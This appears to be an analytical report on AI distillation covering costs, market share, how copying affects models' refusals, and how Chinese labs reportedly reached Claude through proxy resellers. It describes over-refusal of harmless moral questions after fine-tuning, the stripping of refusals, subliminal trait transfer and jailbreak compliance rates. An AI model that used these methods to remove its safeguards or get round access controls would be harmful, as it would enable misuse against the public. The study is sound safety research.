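Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Artificial Analysis gives medians of $2 and $10 for comparable models. It also lists a 98% discount for Fable on input that the provider has cached from an earlier request. Agents get most of the benefit because they resend their earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. Input made up 99% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter in October.

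To compare the options, suppose a million tokens of agent work consist of 10,000 output tokens, 99,000 new input tokens and 891,000 cached input tokens. With Fable 5.2, this costs $0.40 for output, $0.79 for new input and $0.14 for cached input, or $1.33 in total, excluding any cache storage fee.

OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.14 per million tokens across all models in late November, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Open-weight models accounted for 78% of the tokens but a little over a quarter of the spending. That implies an average price of about $0.05 per million for hosted open-weight models and just under $0.50 for closed ones. These figures are approximate because the shares include free usage and the average price doesn't.

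For a local model, suppose the user buys a $2,500 card for a computer they already own and replaces the card after three years. The computer draws 600 watts, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. A 27-billion-parameter model writes 50 tokens a second, reads new input at 2,000 tokens a second and keeps earlier input in memory. At these speeds, the million tokens take just over four minutes.

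| Option | Cost of a million tokens of agent work |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API | $1.33 |
| Average open-weight model through OpenRouter | About $0.05 |
| Local 27-billion-parameter model, in use one hour a day | $0.16 |
| Local 27-billion-parameter model, in use around the clock | $0.013 |

A local model usually saves money compared with a hosted one only if the graphics card is busy for several hours a day. A host has an advantage over a light user because it can keep its processors busy with many customers and read the weights once to produce a token for each of them. Hosts also compete on price, since anyone with suitable hardware can serve an open-weight model. OpenRouter had 78 companies running models on its platform at the start of the year it studied and 131 at the end. People who run a model at home for an hour a day may still have other good reasons to do so,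 such as keeping their data private.

Tasks with long outputs cost more both through the API and on a local card. A million output tokens cost $40 with Fable. On the same assumptions, they cost about $13 on a card used one hour a day, or $1 on one that runs constantly.

However, these options don't provide the same quality of work. Qwen3.8 27B solved 5.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, so it would need about 18 attempts on average for each success, even if every attempt had the same chance. At a few cents per attempt, that could still be cheap if a program can identify the successful one, but if a person has to check all 18, their time would cost far more than the tokens.

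### What a follower doesn't have to pay for

The company that develops a strong teacher pays for the failed experiments as well as the successful ones. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes serving customers, so it isn't a measure of research costs.

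If a provider showed full reasoning traces, a follower could buy them at the API price. DeepSeek's training set for its R1 students contained about 4.3 billion tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, a set of that size would cost about $172,000, or about $690,000 if the follower collected four attempts at each problem and kept one. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on the result would add perhaps $11,000, based on the earlier estimate from s1. A set of a thousand traces of the same average length would cost about $214.

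Even if just 1% of Anthropic's spending in that quarter went into making its models reason better, that would be $100 million, about 145 times the cost of the larger purchase. This supports Anthropic's claim in February 2026, when it accused competitors of copying Claude, that distillation brings powerful capabilities "at a fraction of the cost".

But the follower saves less than the comparison suggests. Distillation starts from a good pre-trained model, which somebody has to pay to train. If Alibaba or Meta has already published one, the follower gets it for free. A company that wants to compete at the frontier has to pre-train its own large model and pay for hardware to serve customers, and distillation doesn't reduce either cost much.

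A shorter lead is the main danger for the provider. Suppose a new model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above the cost of running it, but only until a cheap alternative catches up. With a lead of 12 months, the provider makes $6 billion in profit. With six months it breaks even, and with four it loses $2 billion. In this example, the follower causes a loss if it brings prices down before the provider has earned back its investment, even if it never surpasses the provider or takes all its customers.

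### Revenue, prices and usage in 2026

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that this is already a serious problem. It describes frontier models as "basically commodities" that lose their value within months, and says that open-source and Chinese competitors a few months behind give similar models away. If these free models were destroying the API business, the frontier companies' revenue should be falling, or at least their prices collapsing.

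*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That would be a profit of about $1.8 billion, although companies can leave some costs out of an adjusted figure. Mowshowitz considers the growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards. The reasons given include users' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how long Fable's provider keeps customers' data, and OpenAI's impressive Astra model, but not the availability of free models.

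Prices for the newest models have also held up better than prices for older capabilities. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI to track the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and found that it fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the cost would drop by roughly 50% to 60% in five months. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its release in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*. Five months later, Fable 5.2 cost 20% less. Anthropic kept most of its price by selling a better model, while other companies made last year's performance cheaper.

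*The Price of Progress* attributes the fall in the price of older capabilities partly to better hardware and more efficient algorithms, not only to copying or competition. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

Usage figures look much worse for closed models. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a similar change on Vercel's AI Gateway, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August, their first majority, and the average price per token fell by 23.2%.

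But nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter still goes to closed models. Total spending there grew 8.4 times between early January and late November. Even if closed models had received every dollar in January, their revenue would have grown about sixfold. Most of the growth in open-weight usage must therefore be additional, much of it by agents that would have been too expensive to run on a frontier model. Some of it surely replaced paid work, since closed models' share of spending fell.

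The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% over the same period, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. OpenRouter attributes 33% of the fall to greater use of cached input, 28% to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and 16% to input making up more of the total. Lower launch prices for new models account for about 3%.

A few developers account for much of the open-weight usage. DeepSeek had 46% of that usage over the year but only 31% of the spending on open-weight models. In the week to November 22, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to December 7, a single version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens, about six times as many as the next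 model, even after its usage fell 28% in a week. The open-weight share can change quickly when one model accounts for so much of the usage.

These platforms also don't represent the whole market. Large companies often buy directly from a frontier developer, and some people run models on their own machines. Neither kind of usage appears on OpenRouter, so the data could overstate or understate open models' share of usage. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

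The figures also can't show how much of the competition comes from distillation, because a cheap open-weight model takes the same customers whether its developer trained it on Claude's outputs, its own larger model's outputs, or neither.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated October 26, 2026, is the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. According to Zhou's summary in *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic warns in it that outsiders have tried to copy, distil or reverse-engineer its models, including by sending systematic queries through its API, and may continue. The company says this could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper ones. It also warns that copies might lack its safety controls and that copying could raise national security concerns.

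The warning shows that Anthropic considers distillation a risk to its business, but companies list a very wide range of possible problems in these filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Investors can't judge from the word "could" how likely the harm is or how much money is at stake.

Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, almost 12 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. These commitments depend on continued revenue growth, so the company could get into trouble if growth merely slowed, long before free models had taken most of its customers. Spending on OpenRouter has not kept up with token usage since early October, which may be an early sign of such a slowdown or may only mean that customers have become more careful about waste.

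### Why customers still pay

A frontier provider that has lost its lead on older tests can still have the best model for current work. Customers have reason to want that model, since even the best ones fall short of what many of them need. In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Until models meet that standard, an improvement in reliability can be worth more to a business than a lower price per token. Artificial Analysis spent $26.54 per task when it ran Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, which is expensive for a chatbot's answer but cheap if the task would take a skilled person a day.

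This depends on the provider staying ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use its models to speed up the development of their successors, and a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it can't. That plan suggests Anthropic doesn't expect to rely on an old model for its income.

Providers also sell speed, tools and support. Anthropic offers a mode that generates Fable 5.2's output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, and someone with one graphics card at home can't match that by paying more. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) argues that benchmark leads have a "six- to 12-month half-life" but that switching costs last. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had at least $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies. Customers have built it into the systems they use to test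 and release software, so replacing it takes more than changing a model.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that these ties have limits. If Mowshowitz is right about why growth slowed, many customers moved some of their work when they preferred another company's model. Services such as OpenRouter make this easier by offering many models through one API. Switching costs probably protect a provider best when the alternative is only a little cheaper or better, and would protect it less against an open-weight model that was equally good at a tenth of the price.

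### Matching a hosted product without its outputs

A provider with a narrower product may be in a weaker position. For example, TypeSafe AI offers Jev, a model that makes decisions instead of writing text, only through a hosted API. A customer's program sends Jev a situation, a question and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option.

In October 2026, Duan, Lin and colleagues built an open-weight equivalent without training on Jev's outputs, as described in *General Decision Models* (2026). They had Qwen3.8-27B reason about each question at length and recorded the probabilities it gave the options at the end. They then trained it to give those same probabilities immediately, in the first token of its answer. For a question with options A, B and C, the software uses only the probabilities of those three labels. The model served as its own teacher, so the researchers needed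 neither correct answers nor a stronger model.

They tested the result, SII-Decision-27B, on 10,938 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from a benchmark they had also built.

| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | 73.81 |
| Jev | 78.38 |
| SII-Decision-27B | 79.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 79.49 |

The new model leads Jev by less than one percentage point, so it is safer to call them equal, as Duan and colleagues do. Its probabilities were more accurate than Jev's, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3. It answers a typical query in about 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor with enough memory for the model's 54 gigabytes of 16-bit weights. Both models do worse than leading text-writing models on questions that require specialist knowledge of medicine,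 finance or law.

TypeSafe AI couldn't have prevented this by closing accounts, hiding outputs or changing its terms. The researchers used Jev's API to measure Jev's performance, but the ability they trained into their model came from Qwen. Qwen, an open-weight model, could already do the job slowly, and self-distillation made it fast.

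## What happens to safeguards when abilities are copied

A student model learns only from the text its teacher model produces. Many of a provider's safeguards never appear in that text, because they run as separate programs on the provider's servers or take effect only when someone makes a harmful request. A student can therefore learn a well-guarded model's reasoning without learning which requests that model would refuse.

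### Filters around the model and refusals inside it

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which its parent agency, NIST, now lists as CAISSI) distinguishes system-level safeguards, which run outside the model, from model-level safeguards, which are refusals that developers train into its weights. Filters that block requests on certain subjects are system-level safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measured what American models could do with system-level safeguards switched off, and tested the models' safeguards with the system-level ones switched on.

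Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company found a researcher outside the United States using Claude for work that could have made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher had used only two of its weakest ones. A student model trained on Claude's text would not have those filters, Anthropic's monitoring, or its list of banned accounts.

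Filters can still limit what a student model learns, because a developer can't train on an answer that the provider blocked. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) tried to collect examples of cybersecurity work from Fable before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. The filters spoiled so many of the results that Zhipu gave up. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. This is only Anthropic's account, but it suggests that one provider's filters do little to stop a developer who can get similar text elsewhere.

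### Why worked solutions rarely teach refusal

A student model can learn its teacher's trained-in refusals, but only if the training data contains them. Suppose a developer sends a teacher 100,000 mathematics and programming problems. Hardly any of them give the teacher a reason to refuse, and the developer discards any refusal because it has no answer for the checker to accept.

The student may already refuse harmful requests because the company that developed its starting model trained it to. Fine-tuning on harmless solutions often weakens these refusals. Training rewards the student for matching the solutions and doesn't penalise changes in its replies to harmful requests. The same weights produce both the solutions and the refusals, so a change that helps with algebra can also affect refusals.

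Reasoning traces may weaken safeguards further by changing how the student starts its replies. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed that ordinary chat models usually refuse unsafe requests immediately. DeepSeek-R1 and its 70-billion-parameter student wrote a trace first, and refused only if they concluded in the trace that the request was unsafe. A student that learns to begin with a trace could lose the habit of refusing immediately without learning to consider safety in the trace.

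A model's reasoning trace affects whether it refuses a request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less when researchers held the trace fixed. In the 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the first sentence of the trace was sometimes enough to determine that choice.

### Refusals in DeepSeek-R1's students

Zhou and colleagues compared R1's largest student with Llama 3.3 70B, the chat model DeepSeek fine-tuned to make that student. They sent both models harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of safe replies and includes, for comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that outsiders can use only through its provider.

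| Type of request | Llama 3.3 70B | R1's 70-billion-parameter student | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of company policies and regulations | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Deceptive messages to a chosen victim | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama on all four tests, with a largest drop of 27 points. R1, its teacher, was also less safe than Llama on all four, so the student had few good refusals to learn from. The safety it lost came mostly from Llama's own training. Llama's safeguards were already poor, since it complied with 96% of the requests for deceptive messages.

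The student didn't become more willing to answer in general. It fully answered 94.8% of 250 harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 96.8% for Llama. Its unsafe answers also helped the person asking more than Llama's did, which a count of refusals wouldn't show. On a five-point scale for skill at manipulating the victim, Llama averaged 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), of the telecoms company China Unicom, tested all six R1 students in Chinese. Multiple-choice questions measured whether a model could recognise risky content, and other questions tested whether it refused when it should. Each cell in the table gives two percentages, the first for the chat version of the original model and the second for the student.

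| Student | Recognised risky content | Refused risky questions | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
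| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Four of the six student models were worse at recognising risky content, but four also gave fewer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues stress the decline in recognition, though the table doesn't support the simple claim that distillation removes safety.

DeepSeek lists a chat version as the starting point only for the 70-billion-parameter student. The other five started from versions that hadn't yet been trained to chat and refuse. For those five, the table compares two ways of finishing the same model, one by its original developer and one by DeepSeek, rather than a model before and after distillation.

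Those five students still refused between 59% and 63% of the risky questions. They may have learned to refuse from R1, because DeepSeek's training set also included general tasks. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* supports this explanation. The opening sentences that determined whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused had similar effects in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The two models started from different companies' weights but learned from the same teacher.

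The two studies gave opposite results for the 70-billion-parameter pair, the only one that truly compares the same model before and after distillation. The distilled model was less safe than the original on Zhou and colleagues' tests, but gave half as many harmful answers on Zhang and colleagues' Chinese tests. The tests cover different subjects, and R1's training data may have taught refusals better in Chinese.

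*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop in safety. On prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, the safety score fell from 80% for ordinary chat models to 20% for distilled ones. This study also used chat versions as the comparison, so part of the gap may reflect training that the chat versions had and some of the distilled models never did.

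The study also tested models fine-tuned on written reasoning traces. It counted these separately from distilled models, although such training is distillation if a stronger model wrote the traces. A standard measure of toxic language in these models rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. They also refused 82.7% of simple moral questions with no harmful purpose, up from 0.5%. The training had made refusals less accurate as well as less common.

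Larger shifts in a model's output probabilities often came with larger losses of this kind. Kajitsuka and colleagues similarly found that, in mathematics, student models whose weights changed less also lost less of their earlier ability. A developer who wants to keep the starting model's refusals therefore has some reason to change it as little as possible.

### A medical model and its copy

In the R1 studies, the teacher's developer chose the training data. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) acted as outsiders who could see only the teacher's text. They sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and used 25,000 of the answers to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The experiment cost about $12.

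They then tested the models on 50 harmful medical requests they had written by hand and 5,000 that another model had generated. An automatic classifier judged the replies.

| Model | Unsafe replies to 50 requests (%) | Unsafe replies to 5,000 requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 66 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 46 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 86 | 65.3 |

Training on harmless answers clearly made the student less safe. The larger test confirms the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain. The classifier marked 33 of Meditron's replies to the 50 requests unsafe, yet by a separate measure Meditron gave a real answer to only seven (14%). At least 26 of the replies marked unsafe must therefore have been counted as refusals by the other measure, so the two measures can't both be reliable.

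The experiment also provides little evidence about copying abilities. On the main measure of similarity in meaning, the student was less like Meditron after training (0.42) than before (0.50), though another measure showed a slight increase. Jahan and Sun nevertheless describe the student as a close copy. They showed that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning can damage refusals, which is worrying in itself, but not that the teacher's medical skill had moved into an unsafe model.

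### Dangerous skills from harmless exchanges

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even if the exchanges used to train it contain little about either. It explained that performance on nearly every task depends on general reasoning, so a distilled model that reasons better also gets better at subjects it wasn't trained on. If so, filters for dangerous subjects would not be enough to stop those skills from spreading, because a model could gain them from ordinary programming work.

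The company also wrote that its safeguards "do not transfer" to an unauthorized student model. Anthropic had likewise written in February that such models "lack necessary safeguards" and, more cautiously, that they were "unlikely to retain" the protections of American models.

The September report gives no measurements for either claim. It doesn't identify the teacher, the student or the tests, or give the student's size or the number of exchanges. It also omits the student's test scores before distillation, which are needed to tell what the teacher added. Anthropic may have withheld some of this because it would help people repeat the experiment, but a before-and-after score without the dangerous details would have been enough. The company also sells the models that distillation copies, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

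The claim is plausible up to a point. In experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, some of what student models learned from mathematics carried over to science questions or harder problems. But neither group tested anything dangerous, and Li and colleagues' larger student models gained little. Small models also store fewer facts, and much dangerous work in biology depends on specialist knowledge that better reasoning can't supply.

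Cybersecurity tests of one large open model, Kimi K3, point the other way. Its developer, Moonshot, is among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude on a large scale. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI asked the model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

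The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain this weakness. A student model might learn general programming from its teacher's text but miss a skill the text doesn't show. However, we don't know how much Kimi K3 learned from Claude or how it would have scored otherwise, so we can't use its results to confirm or refute Anthropic's claim.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

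A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats.

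Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another group found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. The effect didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and later training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student takes one small training step, of size *η*, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, the step changes the student's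 weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. A training step that imitates number sequences therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction of the teacher's overall change, which may include a preference for cats. If the two models started from different weights, Δ would describe changes to weights that the student doesn't have, and the argument would fail.

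The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait transfers. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the teacher in the cat experiment had only an instruction.

Researchers now disagree about how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains small adapters like those in Kim and colleagues' study of reasoning style. If that is right, developers who train all of a student model's weights have less to worry about. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

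Hidden inheritance requires a shared base model, so it is unlikely in unauthorized distillation. A Qwen model trained on Claude's text starts from different weights, so it probably won't pick up Claude's hidden faults or its caution this way. The risk is greater when a company distils its own models, as Xiaomi did when it merged several specialists into one. If one of those specialists has a fault, reading or filtering its text may not reveal it, so the developer has to test the student model directly, including on subjects absent from the training data.

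### Teaching safety by distillation

Developers can distil safe behaviour too, if they include it in the training data. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the teacher. They gave it 10,000 harmful requests, each with a written policy for handling that kind of request, and it explained why a request was unsafe before refusing. They then trained three small chat models on these examples with the policies removed, so the students had to learn the reasoning without seeing the rules.

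In a second round, they taught the students to reason about safety only when a request's purpose was disguised. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that each student complied with, and its percentage score on school-level word problems before and after.

| Student | Before | After training on refusals alone | After distilled safety reasoning | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
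| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 42.8 | 23.3 | 6.9 | 63.8 → 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46.7 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 76.0 → 75.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 12.7 | 3.4 | 70.2 → 69.8 |

Harmful compliance fell by more than four-fifths in every model, and mathematics scores hardly changed. The same automatic classifier selected the training examples and scored the results, so the students may partly have learned what that classifier accepts. But the improvement was large and also appeared on three other sets of harmful requests.

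The choice of teacher mattered here, as it does in mathematics. Smaller reasoning models taught the students better than larger ones did, but the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was too weak to serve as a teacher and sometimes gave harmful answers itself.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) misreports these results. It cites Shi and colleagues, alongside Jahan and Sun, as evidence that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training. Shi and colleagues measured no such loss, and their student models became safer.

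Safety can also be added after distillation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and all six of its students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with ordinary reasoning. The refusal rate rose by 18 percentage points and the models' reasoning didn't get noticeably worse.

But a developer can't assume that a teacher's refusals are good training examples. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined why models trained on safety data from a teacher still gave harmful answers. Some of the teacher's reasoning traces didn't identify the request as harmful. Others showed indecision about whether to help, or included useful details such as the components of a poison. Removing every example with such a flaw would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers tried to prevent the flaws as the teacher generated the traces.

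Whether a distilled model has safeguards therefore depends partly on its developer. A developer that distils a model without permission can still train the new model to refuse harmful requests. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests while still helping with legitimate security tests, and it initially limited the most sensitive features to approved partners.

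### What a distilled model adds to the risk

CAISI treats the results of its safeguard tests on open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models, because users can remove their refusals.

Even if users don't remove the refusals, the protection is uneven. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 longer tasks that involved developing working exploits but didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

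Comparing an open-weight student with a guarded model such as Claude overstates the risk the student adds, because people who want an unguarded model can already get one. The relevant comparison is with the best open-weight model they could otherwise run. For someone able to remove refusals, the student's marginal risk is the harm they could do with it beyond what they could do with that other model, once refusals are removed from both. For a casual user who leaves the refusals in place, a student that refuses less can add risk even if it is no more capable.

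The small models distilled from R1 added to the risk mainly by letting people use some of R1's ability on a laptop. They added little for determined users with access to a large server, because DeepSeek published R1 itself at the same time. R1's own safeguards were also weak. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the updated version, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

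A student of a closed frontier model could add more, because its teacher's strongest abilities aren't yet available without the provider's filters. How much more depends on how capable open models already are. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That puts open models about four months behind on those tasks, although Anthropic and OpenAI released much stronger cyber models in April.

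Kimi K3 narrowed the gap somewhat. It scored 32% on the Chrome test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. For someone who could already run GLM-5.2, Kimi K3's gains over that model are a better guide to the added danger than its refusal rate.

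Distillation accounts for only part of such an increase, and nobody has published how large that part is. Moonshot would have trained a new model anyway, with its own data and reinforcement learning. The marginal risk of distilling Claude is how much more capable Claude's text makes the resulting model, or how many months sooner that model reaches a dangerous level. A laboratory could measure this by training two copies of the same open-weight model, one with the frontier model's exchanges and one without, then removing the refusals from both and testing them for the same dangerous skills. Anthropic's research may have included such a comparison, but its September report gives no results from one.

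## Regional bans, resellers and the extraction campaigns reported since 2024

Developers need a closed model's text to train a student on it, and Anthropic's regional ban is meant to stop Chinese companies from buying Claude's. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had about 190 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) between March and July. If its counts are right, the ban didn't keep these companies from using Claude, though it changed how they reached it.

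### What a regional ban can check

A provider infers where its customers are from what they enter when they sign up, how they pay and the internet address that each request comes from. It can't directly see their location or who they work for, so it turns away anyone who appears to be in an unsupported country.

A proxy reseller controls accounts that seem to belong to people in permitted countries, forwards its customers' requests to the provider through them and passes back the replies. In one network that Anthropic describes, most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says resellers open such accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers.

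The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, on September 8, 2026. It describes several other routes. Requests may go through cloud companies, or through services that offer many developers' models and obscure who the original user was. Teams of developers also share premium subscriptions to save money.

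Identity checks make accounts harder to replace, because an invented name and a throwaway email address are no longer enough. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. But a check identifies only the account holder, who may not be the person sending the requests. If an API key has been stolen, for example, the account holder is a genuine customer who might pass. Anthropic also has to notice something wrong with an account before it asks for identification.

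### What resellers do with the traffic

Many of a reseller's customers have nothing to do with AI development. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In February 2026, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic, which made the distillation harder to detect.

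Some resellers also save the exchanges and sell them. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them for distillation. A laboratory that buys its training text this way doesn't need an account, so the provider can ban only the reseller.

Anthropic also accuses another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of setting up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. The hidden ownership and the absence of MiniMax's own models make that inference reasonable, but MiniMax could also be reselling popular models to make money.

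According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to collect training material. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing surveillance data about a particular person. A request to DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its regional ban did not block requests even from users who would have been alarmed to learn that an American company was receiving their data.

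### The public record

The accusations began in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. According to Scientific American, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic notes that Google also published a report on the problem that year.

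Anthropic made its next accusation, against Alibaba, in a letter to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, Euronext reported. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but defended the use of distillation to make smaller and more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

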